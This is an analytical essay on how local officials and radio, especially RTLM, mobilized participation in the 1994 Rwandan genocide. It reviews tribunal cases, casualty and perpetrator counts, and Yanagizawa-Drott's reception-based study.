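# Local authorities and radio in mobilizing participation in the Rwandan genocide

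## The Rwandan state, the radio stations and the killing of 1994

The Rwandan genocide was the organized killing of Rwanda's Tutsi minority between 6 April and 19 July 1994. The killers were soldiers, party militias and a very large number of civilians from the Hutu majority. Many of them killed close to their own homes, with machetes and clubs. Several scholarly estimates put the number of Tutsi killed at around half a million, while the Rwandan government's count is about a million.

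One explanation for why ordinary Hutu men took part in the genocide is radio, above all Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a nominally private station on which Hutu hardliners called for the extermination of the Tutsi. Another is the influence of people they dealt with in person, such as the official who summoned a meeting, the militia leader at the bar and the neighbours who were already joining in. Both explanations could be true, but the evidence for each comes from different records, and interpreting those records takes some knowledge of the war, the state, the stations and the courts.

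### From the invasion to the fall of the government

Tutsi formed the ruling elite until a Hutu revolution began in 1959. Rwanda became independent from Belgium in 1962 as a Hutu-dominated state, and repeated violence drove large numbers of Tutsi into neighbouring countries. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel movement made up mainly of those refugees' children, invaded from Uganda with about four thousand trained soldiers, according to the economist Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014). Rival political parties entered Rwandan politics the following year, while the war continued. In August 1993 President Juvénal Habyarimana and the RPF signed a peace agreement at Arusha, in Tanzania, which provided for a transitional government. The United Nations sent peacekeepers with a weak mandate to help install the new government, but the process stalled.

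On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the plane carrying Habyarimana and the president of Burundi, killing both. Within hours the Presidential Guard and other elite units were killing people in the neighbourhoods of the capital, Kigali. Within days hardliners from several Hutu parties, known as Hutu Power, had taken over the government. In *The Psychology of Threat in Intergroup Conflict*, McDoom (2012) argues that the move to multiparty politics and the assassination let extremists capture the state and use it to commit genocide. The RPF meanwhile defeated the army, and on 19 July it swore in a new government.

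### The ladder from prefect to responsable

The state apparatus that the hardliners captured reached almost every household. McDoom (2005), in *Rwanda's Ordinary Killers*, gives the number and size of units at most levels, and Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, gives the number of cells. The averages for the two upper levels are calculated from McDoom's average for the sector. The average for the cell comes from the 87 cells he surveyed, which ranged from 174 to 2,902 residents.

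| Unit | Official in charge | Number | Average residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefecture | Prefect | 11 | about 650,000 |
| Commune | Burgomaster | 145 | about 50,000 |
| Sector | Conseiller | about 1,490 | about 4,800 |
| Cell | Responsable | about 6,300 | about 900 |

The prefect represented the national government, answered for public order and could call on the army and the gendarmerie, according to Rwanda Heritage's *Attributions of local administration authorities*, a government list of official duties. In daily life the burgomaster mattered more. The president appointed him, and he controlled the communal police. The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), the United Nations court for the genocide, tried Jean-Paul Akayesu, the burgomaster of Taba. The prosecutors' *Amended Indictment* alleged that a burgomaster's real authority went well beyond his legal powers. According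 to the ICTR's summary, Akayesu admitted at his trial that the people of Taba respected him and followed his orders. The conseiller and the responsable had less formal power, but they lived among the people they administered, and a responsable usually knew them personally.

These officials were used to calling residents out for umuganda, the compulsory communal labour, and before the genocide they were already organizing night patrols and roadblocks. Human Rights Watch's *The Organization*, a chapter of the advocacy group's investigation of the genocide, describes how the interim government used the same routines. Callixte Kalimanzira, the senior official at the interior ministry, ordered meetings about "security". Prefects passed the order to burgomasters, who set the dates and alerted conseillers and responsables. On 19 April the burgomaster of Bwakira told his subordinates to summon residents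 with whistles and drums so that nobody would miss the meetings. Conseillers and their subordinates went from house to house signing up every adult man for duty, or posted the rota where public notices usually hung. For a massacre, burgomasters brought the crowd, and soldiers or former soldiers usually commanded it.

The burgomaster also controlled the distribution of land, which was scarce, and men who killed expected to get their victims' fields. He issued identity cards and travel permits. He kept the population register and so had the last word on who was Tutsi. The burgomaster of Bwakira traced one family to a 1948 file, found a Hutu great-grandfather and ruled that no one was to harm the children. Burgomasters ordered or allowed police, militia or other residents to burn the houses of men who refused to join. They offered cash, food and drink to those who hesitated.

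This system did not work exactly as its formal structure would suggest. Orders were to seek out the "enemy" and did not mention killing. On 10 April the acting army chief of staff and the defence ministry each ordered troops to stop killing civilians, but neither enforced the order, and like-minded officers passed the opposite instruction among themselves. Human Rights Watch concluded that power depended more on commitment to the killing than on rank. Sub-prefects overshadowed prefects, and party leaders took over where officials held back.

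Human Rights Watch's documents are strong evidence of what officials ordered and how far down the orders reached, but weaker evidence of why a given man obeyed, since he might also have feared the rebels, wanted a field or gone along with his brothers. They also show why the organizers needed civilians. The trained militias, the best known of which was the ruling party's Interahamwe, had about two thousand members in Kigali before 6 April and fewer elsewhere. They grew to between twenty and thirty thousand once the killing started. According to Human Rights Watch, a rapid extermination required hundreds of thousands of people, most of them to search, guard, spy, burn and loot.

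### RTLM and Radio Rwanda

Rwanda had two national radio stations in April 1994, the state-owned Radio Rwanda and RTLM. RTLM went on air in July 1993, a month before the Arusha agreement. Members of Hutu Power set it up, Habyarimana backed it, and the wealthy businessman Félicien Kabuga helped organize it. Another founder, Ferdinand Nahimana, had earlier directed the agency that regulated the mass media; at RTLM he wrote editorials and gave journalists scripts to read. After 6 April the station in effect spoke for the new government, and kept broadcasting until the RPF took power.

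RTLM soon became the most popular station in the country. Citing earlier research, Yanagizawa-Drott reports that listeners considered it a credible source of news and distrusted Radio Rwanda, which had told them little about the progress of the war. On the morning after the president's death, Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music while RTLM gave the news. RTLM's announcers talked about RPF atrocities, Tutsi civilians conspiring with the rebels and a coming Tutsi takeover, and they called Tutsi *inyenzi* (cockroaches). They also told listeners that the authorities wanted Tutsi dead and would not punish anyone for killing them, and that a Hutu who refused to help might count as an accomplice of the enemy.

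Yanagizawa-Drott describes Radio Rwanda as far less extreme than RTLM and largely inactive in the opening weeks. The contrast is fair but incomplete, because the politician Shingiro Mbonyumutwa told Radio Rwanda's listeners that the Tutsi meant to exterminate them. Radio was also tied to the chain of command on the ground. Human Rights Watch found that Interahamwe leaders used RTLM in mid-June to recall their men to Kigali. A man who acted on such a message was obeying both a leader and a broadcast, so a count of participants cannot separate the influence of the two.

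Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans, because newspapers hardly reached the countryside and few people there could read them. No data exist on how many people in each place tuned in. In the communes that Yanagizawa-Drott studied, an average of 34 per cent of households owned a radio at the 1991 census. Ownership is a poor guide to the size of the audience, because neighbours could listen together and RTLM's two transmitters left many hilly areas without a signal.

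### Counting the dead

Most scholars estimate the number of Tutsi dead by subtracting those still alive in July 1994 from those living in Rwanda before April. Both numbers are uncertain. In *Contested counting*, McDoom (2020) starts from about 800,000 Tutsi, using local registers in which they made up 10.8 per cent of the population. He subtracts 278,000 to 309,000 survivors, a range he derives from a 2006 government census of survivors. That leaves 491,000 to 522,000 dead, nearly two thirds of all Tutsi in the country.

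Human Rights Watch had earlier arrived at a similar figure, 507,000, partly by coincidence. It started from a lower Tutsi population, 657,000, and assumed far fewer survivors, 150,000, and the two differences nearly cancel out. Marijke Verpoorten starts from 812,000 Tutsi, allows for 150,000 to 300,000 survivors, and gets 512,000 to 662,000 deaths. Gérard Prunier's estimate of 800,000 to 850,000 assumes a larger Tutsi share of the population and only 130,000 survivors.

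The highest and lowest estimates are less plausible. In a census of victims in 2000, the Rwandan government counted 1,074,017 dead of all groups and classed almost 94 per cent of them as Tutsi. McDoom rejects that figure because, with survivors added, it implies a Tutsi population of 1.3 million before the genocide. That would be a slightly larger share of the population than in colonial times, before the mass flight of Tutsi into exile. Christian Davenport and Allan Stam made the lowest estimate, 206,000 to 376,000 Tutsi dead. They assumed a Tutsi population of 506,000, but the 1991 census had found 597,000 and probably undercounted Tutsi.

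The organizers of the genocide also murdered Hutu opponents, and RPF soldiers killed Hutu civilians as they advanced. Two widely cited estimates of the RPF's victims range from 25,000 to 45,000, and McDoom treats them as a minimum.

### Counting the participants

Most figures on participation come from gacaca, the community courts that Rwanda set up from 2001 to try genocide suspects and closed in 2012 (Human Rights Watch 2014). Residents of each cell listed who had lived there in April 1994, who had died and who was accused. The law sorted suspects into categories. Category 1 covered planners, organizers and leaders, including militia leaders. Category 2 covered other killers, their accomplices and people who had taken part in serious attacks. Yanagizawa-Drott counts about 77,000 prosecutions in Category 1 and 433,000 in Category 2, and for brevity calls them "militia violence" and "individual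 violence".

The 1996 genocide law, which Straus quotes, placed in the top category anyone who had used a position of authority, down to the level of the cell, to commit or encourage the crimes. A conseiller who led an attack and an Interahamwe member who joined it could therefore both have ended up in the category now called militia violence, although much of the dispute is about the difference between them.

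The records have other faults. In Human Rights Watch's *Justice Compromised* (2011), some convicted prisoners say that officials and private individuals manipulated trials, while some survivors complain that perpetrators escaped arrest. McDoom compared handwritten lists he had collected from 20 pilot sectors in 2003 with the national gacaca summary of 2007 and found that the numbers of survivors almost never matched. The summary was too low in half the sectors, by a fifth on average, and too high in the other half, by nearly a half. He tested the counts of survivors, not suspects, but the mismatch is a reason to expect a lot of noise in any figure for a single locality.

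Straus estimated the number of attackers without using the courts' totals. He asked a national sample of sentenced prisoners, all of whom had confessed, how many people had taken part in their attack and how many cells those people came from. The answers averaged 22 attackers per cell, which he multiplied by the 5,852 cells where he judged that genocide had occurred. He then raised the result to account for soldiers and for changes in the groups over time, and lowered it slightly for places with few attacks. Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell (2023), in *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, went back to the records of about 1.6 million gacaca trials and matched those that belonged to the same person.

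| Source | Who counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Straus | Members of groups that killed or tried to kill or seriously injure | 175,000–210,000 |
| Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues | People found guilty of a violent offence | 229,069–234,155 |
| Yanagizawa-Drott | Prosecutions in Categories 1 and 2 | about 510,000 |
| Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues | People found guilty of any offence, including looting | 847,233–888,307 |

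Much of the spread comes from definitions, because more people were prosecuted than convicted and counts that include looters are higher than counts of killers alone. McDoom's total, 423,000, falls between the others. *Why Some Killed and Others Did Not* (McDoom 2020) estimates that one in five Hutu men committed an act of violence, while McDoom told LSE, his university, that one in four adult Hutu men organized or committed one. Straus's range amounts to 14 to 17 per cent of active Hutu men aged 18 to 54. McDoom's 423,000 would be a third of that same group of about 1.26 million men, so the two men's percentages evidently refer to different populations and cannot be compared directly. On any of these figures, very many people took part in the violence, but most Hutu men did not.

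### Four questions in one dispute

Arguments about radio and local authority often conflate questions that need different evidence. Explaining why the genocide began requires evidence about national politics (the war, the assassination and the hardliners' seizure of the government), which a village's radio reception or the character of its conseiller cannot provide.

The date when killing began varied widely from place to place. In the cell that McDoom studied in Nkuli commune, in the north, attacks started on 7 April. In his two southern cells, in Maraba and Shyanda communes, they started thirteen and eighteen days after the president's death. A single national shock cannot explain that gap. Straus also found that when the violence started and who controlled it varied across the country, but how civilians were mobilized once it was under way varied much less.

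Men who killed and men who stayed at home often lived under the same officials and within range of the same broadcasts, so explaining why individuals joined requires comparing men within the same community. Wartime fear does not fully explain the difference either, since many of the Hutu whom McDoom surveyed saw Tutsi as the enemy in 1994 but committed no violence.

The number of deaths cannot be inferred from the number of participants alone. The confessed prisoners in Straus's sample admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. If 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate, they account for about a quarter of 500,000 deaths, and some 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and especially zealous killers account for the rest. The prisoners had reasons to understate what they had done, and Straus offers the numbers only as an illustration. But if he is even roughly right, a broadcast or an official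 could have drawn thousands of men into the attacks while adding comparatively few deaths, and the share of prosecutions traced to RTLM would not show what share of the deaths it caused.

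## The tribunal case against the founders of RTLM

The most influential early argument that radio caused killings in Rwanda came from a criminal trial. On 3 December 2003, three ICTR judges convicted two founders of RTLM and a newspaper editor of genocide, conspiracy to commit genocide, incitement to genocide and crimes against humanity. Ferdinand Nahimana, a historian, had done more than anyone to create the station. Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, a lawyer at the foreign ministry, sat with him on its steering committee and led the Coalition pour la Défense de la République (CDR), a party that admitted only Hutu. Hassan Ngeze owned and edited the newspaper *Kangura*, which had urged Hutu to unite against the Tutsi since 1990. According to Justice Info's *Ngeze and Nahimana Get Life Sentences, Barayagwiza to Serve 27 Yrs* (2003), Nahimana and Ngeze received life sentences. The tribunal reduced Barayagwiza's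 sentence to 35 years because it had violated his rights before the trial.

### From broadcast to attack

The ICTR's *Judgement and Sentence* (2003) in the Media Case sets out, step by step, how the judges believed RTLM's broadcasts contributed to killings. Announcers first taught listeners to see all Tutsi as the enemy. They applied *Inkotanyi*, a name for RPF fighters, to Tutsi civilians, and on 15 May 1994 the editor-in-chief, Gaspard Gahigi, said on air that the war was between the Hutu and the Tutsi. Announcers also named particular people as rebel accomplices, often on flimsy grounds. In March 1994 Noël Hitimana accused a banana hauler of working for the RPF, apparently because the man had built himself a large house. Militiamen heard such names at their roadblocks, where a witness quoted in the court's summary, *Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* (2003), said radios and weapons were the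 two key objects to be seen. Attacks followed, and the judges concluded that the broadcasts had helped to cause some of the deaths, "to varying degrees".

The clearest instance took place in Nyamirambo, a district of Kigali, on 7 or 8 April. François-Xavier Nsanzuwera, then the Kigali prosecutor, testified that RTLM broadcast a car's licence plate number and warned the men at the roadblocks that the car was carrying Inkotanyi. Désiré Nshunguyinka, a friend of the late President Habyarimana, was in the car with three of his relatives. They reached a roadblock almost immediately after the broadcast, and the men there killed all four. The guards probably would not have singled out a friend of the president without the broadcast.

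RTLM's role in the death of Daniel Kabaka, a Tutsi landlord in Kigali, is much less clear. His tenant testified that Hitimana accused Kabaka on air in March of giving money to the RPF. On the night of 7 or 8 April someone attacked the house with a grenade, RTLM named Kabaka again, and within days gendarmes shot him and his twelve-year-old daughter. But the government had already arrested Kabaka as a suspected accomplice in 1990, and a local "crisis committee" was going from house to house with a list, checking identity cards. The tenant was unsure of the dates and acknowledged that nobody mentioned RTLM at the time of the killing. The judges still blamed the broadcasts, because they had seen no evidence that anyone suspected Kabaka between his release and the first broadcast. That is a weak basis for the finding because, as the defence pointed out, the gendarmes could have known about him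 from 1990.

RTLM also directed attackers to places. On 12 April Hitimana visited the Islamic Cultural Centre in Kigali, where several hundred Tutsi had taken refuge, and asked some Hutu youths why they were bringing food to *inyenzi*. About an hour later, according to a witness, another announcer, Kantano Habimana, said that armed *inyenzi* were in the centre and that the army must know about it. The refugees had no weapons. Soldiers and Interahamwe surrounded the compound the next morning and killed almost everyone. The same witness described an 11 April broadcast in which RTLM told Tutsi who had fled to go home, because people searching for guns would destroy any empty house. Most of those who obeyed died the same day.

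Straus counts only about ten of these attacks in the whole judgment, and most happened in Kigali. Outside the capital, RTLM named the medical director of the Cyangugu region, in the south-west, on 3 April, and a few days later killers burned him to death outside his house. In Butare, in the south, a priest called Father Ngoga died eleven days after an announcer accused him of taking part in the fighting. Soldiers, gendarmes or men already at a roadblock carried out the three Kigali attacks described above. Even proof that the broadcasts caused those attacks would not explain why farmers joined the killing in the countryside.

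### How strong the inference was

The judges did not accept every link that the prosecution proposed between broadcasts and killings. RTLM had repeatedly attacked the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, and the information minister, Faustin Rucogoza, and both were killed on 7 April. The judges found no clear causal connection in either case, because prominent politicians could have been targeted for many other reasons. They thought radio mattered more for obscure people, whose names and whereabouts listeners would not otherwise have known. This reasoning is sensible, but it applies better when RTLM broadcast a stranger's licence plate than when it named a man whose neighbours already knew him.

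The best evidence in the case that a listener had acted on a broadcast concerned an attack in which nobody died. In March 1994 Habimana mocked a Hutu human rights activist on air and asked whether there were not enough men to take care of her. Immediately afterwards three men chased her in the street, and one exposed himself and asked whether that was enough to shut her up, plainly in response to what Habimana had said.

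Elsewhere the judges relied on weaker evidence. They took the fear of people whom RTLM had named, and the "widespread perception" among witnesses that the station was getting people killed, as indications of causation. They gave particular weight to telephone calls that Alison Des Forges, the historian who led Human Rights Watch's investigation, had received from Rwandans desperate to "stop that radio". The calls are good evidence of what people in danger believed, and those people were well placed to notice a pattern, but they could not know how many of the attackers would have come without the broadcasts.

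The evidence was also selective, because the judges worked mainly from broadcasts that the prosecution and defence had chosen, and some recordings no longer existed. Nobody compared what happened to people RTLM named with what happened to similar people it did not name. Scholarship on the broadcasts has some of the same problems. In *Studying "Radio Machete"*, Richards, Baele and Coan (2019) criticize it for looking only at RTLM, sampling inconsistently from mismatched databases, depending on translations and making too little effort to design valid and reliable methods.

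For the genocide as a whole, the judges relied on a metaphor. When the defence argued that the president's assassination set off the killing, they replied that if the assassination was the trigger, RTLM, *Kangura* and the CDR were "the bullets in the gun", and that the killing resulted "at least in part" from their message. That wording would fit almost any size of effect. The metaphor also groups a radio station with a political party whose militia distributed weapons and ran roadblocks, though an account of participation has to distinguish between the two.

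### Incitement and instigation

The judges did not need to settle any of this for one of the charges, direct and public incitement to commit genocide. Incitement is an inchoate crime, so a person can be guilty of it even if nobody acts on the appeal. Prosecutors must prove that the accused publicly and directly called for genocide and intended it. In the earlier trial of the burgomaster Jean-Paul Akayesu, the tribunal had found a causal relationship between his speech and the massacres that followed, but the judges in the Media Case noted that a conviction for incitement did not require one. They also cited the Nuremberg conviction of the Nazi publisher Julius Streicher, although prosecutors there had not tied his newspaper to any particular act of violence.

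Instigating genocide is different because an instigator shares responsibility for a crime that someone else actually committed. Prosecutors must show that the instigator's words contributed substantially to the killer's conduct, but they do not have to show that the killer would otherwise have refrained from killing.

A conviction for instigation gives little idea of how much violence radio caused, because a court decides whether the accused is guilty, and a small number of proven killings can be enough. A station that prompted ten murders and one that prompted a hundred thousand could lead to the same verdict, although the sentences might differ. Measuring radio's effect on participation would require estimating how many men would have joined in if the station had been silent, which the tribunal had no reason to do.

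### What survived the appeal

On 28 November 2007 the tribunal's Appeals Chamber threw out much of the judgment.

| Accused | Sentence in 2003 | Convictions left in 2007 | Sentence in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahimana | Life | Incitement and persecution, for failing to prevent or punish RTLM broadcasts after 6 April | 30 years |
| Barayagwiza | 35 years | Genocide, extermination and persecution, for his part in the crimes of CDR members and their militia | 32 years |
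| Ngeze | Life | Incitement through *Kangura*; aiding genocide and extermination in Gisenyi | 35 years |

The tribunal could try only crimes committed in 1994. The trial judges treated incitement as a crime that continues until the violence it calls for takes place, which let them include everything RTLM had broadcast since July 1993. The appeal judges held that incitement is complete as soon as the words are broadcast, so the 1993 broadcasts could serve only as context.

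The appeals judges considered the 1994 broadcasts from before and after the president's death on 6 April separately. They found that between 1 January and 6 April RTLM had stirred up ethnic hatred, but that the prosecution had not proved it directly called for genocide. They also rejected the causal link between those early broadcasts and later killings, reasoning that the more time passed between a broadcast and a death, the more likely it was that something else had caused the death. For the period after 6 April, they upheld the trial judges' findings that some of the broadcasts had directly incited genocide and that the broadcasts had contributed substantially to acts of genocide.

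The Appeals Chamber reversed Nahimana's genocide conviction because the prosecution had not shown that he took an active part in the broadcasts after 6 April. It upheld his convictions for incitement and persecution as a superior, because he had the power to prevent or punish his subordinates' crimes and failed to do so. The prosecution had not charged him with genocide on that basis. The chamber also reversed all of Barayagwiza's convictions that rested on RTLM, because there was not enough proof that he could still control its staff once the genocide had begun.

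After the appeal, none of the three men stood convicted of genocide for anything RTLM had broadcast. The appeal judges upheld the finding that the later broadcasts contributed to killings, but they did not retry the facts and asked only whether a reasonable court could have reached that conclusion. Months of earlier propaganda may well have made listeners more willing to kill. The judges did not find otherwise, only that the prosecution had not proved it beyond reasonable doubt.

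### "Radio machete" and the refusal to jam it

Nsanzuwera told the trial judges that after 6 April some Rwandans called the station "Radio Machete". The name caught on abroad, along with a much stronger view of the station's influence than the appeal judges later accepted. Straus's *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* collects some examples of this view. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in 1994, compared radio in Rwanda to "the voice of God" and thought many listeners would take its calls for violence as permission. The journalist Linda Melvern called RTLM "a propaganda weapon unlike any other". Samantha Power, who wrote about the American response to the genocide, described killers with a machete in one hand and a transistor radio in the other.

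Des Forges testified at the trial about a report that a burgomaster had told people to listen to the radio and treat what it said as if it came from him. If the report is accurate, some listeners may have obeyed RTLM partly because a local official had told them to.

Dallaire wanted RTLM jammed, which might have saved many lives if the radio was as powerful as he believed. Power's *Bystanders to Genocide* (2001) describes how the United States rejected the idea. On 5 May 1994 Frank Wisner, a senior Pentagon official, advised the White House that jamming would be "ineffective and expensive". The only suitable aircraft cost about $8,500 an hour to fly and needed a fairly secure area to operate in. The mountains would weaken its signal, and international broadcasting conventions were also an obstacle. Wisner preferred to use aircraft for relief supplies.

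The cost was trivial compared with what was at stake, and the legal objection looks weak when a station is helping men at roadblocks find their victims. It is less clear whether jamming would have worked, since the killing had gone on for a month by 5 May. The political scientist Alan Kuperman, whom Straus cites, doubts that the broadcasts were essential, partly because military officials had their own communication networks. Judging by the trial evidence, jamming would have helped most in Kigali and in the first days, when announcers were broadcasting licence plates and hiding places.

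Richard Carver, who has written on broadcasting in Africa, made a more basic objection. According to Straus, Carver faulted most commentators for never establishing that the propaganda caused the violence. Hateful transcripts are evidence of what the announcers wanted, but they are not enough to show how the broadcasts affected listeners.

In *Inciting Genocide with Words* (2015), the legal scholar and anthropologist Richard Ashby Wilson argued that the tribunal's judges kept asserting causal connections in incitement cases even though the crime did not require them, and so blurred what prosecutors had to prove. He drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker does in saying something, such as urging or ordering, and the effect the words have. Wilson held that courts should judge incitement by the urging alone. His argument is about how courts should reason and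 does not depend on how large an effect RTLM had.

### The unfinished case against Félicien Kabuga

The trial of Félicien Kabuga, the businessman who chaired RTLM's steering committee, might have added evidence about who controlled the station. He avoided arrest until French police caught him in May 2020. Prosecutors at the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT), which took over the ICTR's remaining work, accused him of running RTLM with others to spread hatred and of raising money to arm the Interahamwe. He pleaded not guilty. His lawyers said he was just a businessman with a minimal role at RTLM, according to Justice Info's *Neither tried nor released, Kabuga has died* (2026).

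Nahimana's testimony in the Media Case fits poorly with that defence. He recalled that in February or March 1994 RTLM reported that a man driving to Cyangugu had Inkotanyi in his vehicle. He said Kabuga then summoned the director, the editor and two announcers to a committee meeting, and told the managers to give the man a right of reply. The trial judges found Nahimana evasive and treated his evidence with caution. If Nahimana was telling the truth about this, Kabuga could correct the station when he chose to, at least before 6 April.

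No court will now decide the case against Félicien Kabuga. The IRMCT's *Termination of Proceedings in the Case Against Félicien Kabuga* (2026) describes how it ended. The trial opened in The Hague on 29 September 2022, and the judges had heard 24 prosecution witnesses by March 2023, when Kabuga's declining health stopped the hearings. In June they ruled him unfit to stand trial. A majority wanted to continue examining the evidence under an alternative procedure, but in August the appeal judges held that the court's rules did not allow it. The trial judges suspended the case indefinitely in September. European states were unwilling to take Kabuga in, and he was too ill to fly to Rwanda.

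Kabuga died in custody on 16 May 2026, and four days later the judges closed the case without a verdict. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that a judicial inquiry published in July attributed his death to a suspected heart attack but could not confirm the cause because his family had refused an autopsy.

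## Radio reception and prosecutions: the Yanagizawa-Drott study

The tribunal could not estimate how many men would have stayed at home if RTLM had been silent, because it had no comparison group. Yanagizawa-Drott used Rwanda's hills to find one. Hills block FM signals, so one village could be without RTLM while another a few kilometres away received it clearly. If the hills cut off some villages more or less by chance, the two groups should have been alike in other respects, and a gap between them in genocide prosecutions would reflect the broadcasts. He concluded that RTLM accounted for about a tenth of all participation, which is far less than the name "Radio Machete" suggests but would still be some 51,000 people.

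### How the hills separate listeners from non-listeners

The Rwandan government's information office gave Yanagizawa-Drott the details of two RTLM transmitters, one of 1,000 watts on Mount Muhe in the north-west and one of 100 watts in Kigali. He entered these into software that broadcast engineers use to plan coverage. For each 90-metre square of a grid, the software predicted signal strength from the distance to the transmitter and the terrain in between. He counted a square as covered if an ordinary receiver could have picked up the station there. A village's coverage is the share of its area in covered squares.

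By this measure RTLM's reach was poor. The average village had coverage over 18.5 per cent of its area. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, used the same data and found a median of only 10 per cent. About a fifth of villages had no reception, and just 104 of the 1,065 in the sample had a signal over at least half their area.

Simply comparing villages with good and bad reception would be misleading. RTLM's founders probably put the transmitters where they expected a sympathetic audience, and the main one, on Mount Muhe, stands in what was the political base of Hutu Power. Few Tutsi lived in the north to begin with, the RPF advanced from there, and the violence was worse in the south. Prosecutions would therefore tend to be low near the main transmitter whatever RTLM broadcast, and the comparison could hide a real effect.

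Yanagizawa-Drott therefore compared villages only with others in the same commune. He also adjusted for each village's position, its distance from the nearest transmitter, its average altitude and how hilly it was. What remains is mostly a matter of whether a hilltop happened to stand between the village and the antenna. The equation he estimated is:

$$\log(h_{ci}) = \beta r_{ci} + X'_{ci}\pi + \gamma_c + \varepsilon_{ci}$$

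Here $h_{ci}$ is the number of people prosecuted in village $i$ of commune $c$, and $r_{ci}$ is the share of the village with reception, from 0 to 1. $X_{ci}$ stands for the adjustments just listed and $\pi$ for their effects. $\gamma_c$ is a separate constant for each commune, and $\varepsilon_{ci}$ is everything the equation leaves out. The main estimate is $\beta$, the effect of going from no reception to full reception, which is a proportional change because the equation uses the logarithm of prosecutions. Twenty villages had no prosecutions, and zero has no logarithm, so he added one to every village's count.

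The commune constant helps separate the influence of radio from that of local authorities because it limits the comparison to villages in the same commune. A burgomaster governed all of those villages, so the comparison removes his influence, whether he pushed the killing forward or held it back. It also removes any effect RTLM had on a whole commune or the whole country, such as encouraging the men in government. The estimate therefore covers only the part of RTLM's influence that depended on whether people in a particular place could receive it.

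Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether reception was correlated with other village features that might have affected the violence. He found no significant relationship between reception and population, population density, the direction of the slope, or the distance to a town, a road or the border. This is somewhat reassuring, but the census recorded ethnicity, schooling and wealth only by commune, so he could not make the most useful check, which was whether villages with good reception had more Tutsi residents than their neighbours.

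### Villages, sectors and cells

Yanagizawa-Drott calls his units villages, and Danning calls them cells because the gacaca courts sat in cells, but they were probably sectors. The average village in the sample had 4,850 residents, almost exactly the size of the average sector, while a cell had about 900. Multiplying 4,850 by the country's 1,513 villages gives 7.3 million people, roughly the whole population. Yanagizawa-Drott also places the commune one level above the village, and the commune was one level above the sector.

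Each of these villages thus had its own conseiller and several cells, each with a responsable. If hills blocked the signal at random, energetic and reluctant conseillers should have been spread evenly between villages with good and bad reception. But a village with 10 per cent coverage might contain one well-placed cell where everybody heard RTLM and others where nobody did. The data cannot show which cells the attackers came from.

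The sample leaves out nearly a third of the villages, mainly because Yanagizawa-Drott had to match records by name. Spellings varied between sources, and some communes had two villages with the same name. He also dropped some villages near the northern and north-eastern borders, where the software's predictions were wrong. Those villages had only 1.9 per cent of all prosecutions. Spelling is unlikely to have much to do with radio reception, so the gaps probably make the estimates less precise without biasing them.

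### More prosecutions where RTLM came in

Villages with full coverage had an estimated 62 to 69 per cent more prosecutions than villages with none, depending on which adjustments Yanagizawa-Drott included. Very few villages were near either extreme, so he also reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in coverage, about 22 percentage points, is associated with 12 to 13 per cent more prosecutions. The figure is 13 to 14 per cent for Category 1 prosecutions and 10 to 11 per cent for Category 2, a difference well within the margin of error.

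The estimates are imprecise. With all the adjustments, the 95 per cent confidence interval for full coverage runs from an increase of about 2 per cent to one of about 157 per cent. The result for Category 2 alone is significant only at the 10 per cent level. A standard deviation in coverage is also larger than the differences the method uses, which are those within communes, because 72 per cent of the variation lies between communes. Villages in the same commune typically differed in coverage by about 12 percentage points, which would imply 6 per cent more prosecutions.

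Prosecutions are also an imperfect record of who took part, and errors in them would bias the estimate of RTLM's effect if they were related to reception. If RTLM caused more deaths in a village, fewer witnesses would have survived to accuse anyone, and the estimate would be too low. But Radio Rwanda was still broadcasting after the war, when RTLM was off the air, so people in villages with good reception might have learned more about the courts and brought more cases, which would make the estimate too high.

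Yanagizawa-Drott used Radio Rwanda as a placebo. If radio in general produced more violence or more court cases, villages with good Radio Rwanda reception should also have had more prosecutions. But the estimated effect of Radio Rwanda reception on total prosecutions was almost exactly zero, and the RTLM estimate stayed about the same when he included both stations in the equation.

The Radio Rwanda placebo test is weaker evidence than it looks. The station covered 86 per cent of the average village, which left few badly served villages for comparison. The margin of error around the station's estimated effect is wide enough to include an effect as large as RTLM's. Radio Rwanda also spread virulent rhetoric, which Richards and colleagues criticize the literature for neglecting. If its broadcasts also encouraged killing, a result of zero is harder to reconcile with the idea that incitement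 on the radio drew people into the violence.

A household survey from 1999 and 2000 provides a more persuasive check because it does not rely on court records. Women in 332 villages reported how many children they had borne and how many had died, including adult children. Mortality was higher where RTLM reception had been better, but only in households that had lived in the village during the genocide. The pattern appeared mainly among sons, as one would expect if the genocide was responsible, since the killers disproportionately targeted males. The survey did not record whether the deaths were violent, and it could only reach families with a surviving mother. Still, it is hard to see how bias in the gacaca courts could have produced this result.

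RTLM's effect also seems to have been weaker where more people had been to school. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that it was about 50 per cent weaker in communes where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was six percentage points higher, but his published coefficients suggest that a difference of that size would cancel nearly the whole average effect. He thinks literate people could check RTLM against newspapers, of which Rwanda had at least 30. That is plausible, but few newspapers reached the countryside, and communes with more schooling differed in many ways besides literacy. He also found a weaker effect on Category 2 prosecutions where Tutsi made up a larger share of the population, perhaps because attacking them looked riskier.

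### From neighbouring villages to 51,000 people

RTLM may also have affected places that could not receive it. To test for spillover, Yanagizawa-Drott calculated the share of people within 10 kilometres of each village, excluding the village's own residents, who had reception. Where that share was one standard deviation (18 percentage points) higher, the village had 47.6 per cent more Category 1 prosecutions. Reception between 10 and 20 kilometres away made no detectable difference.

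The spillover looks far larger than the direct effect partly because it involves many more people. About 96,600 people lived within 10 kilometres of an average village, twenty times the village's own population. Per person, reception nearby had about a fifth of the effect of reception in the village.

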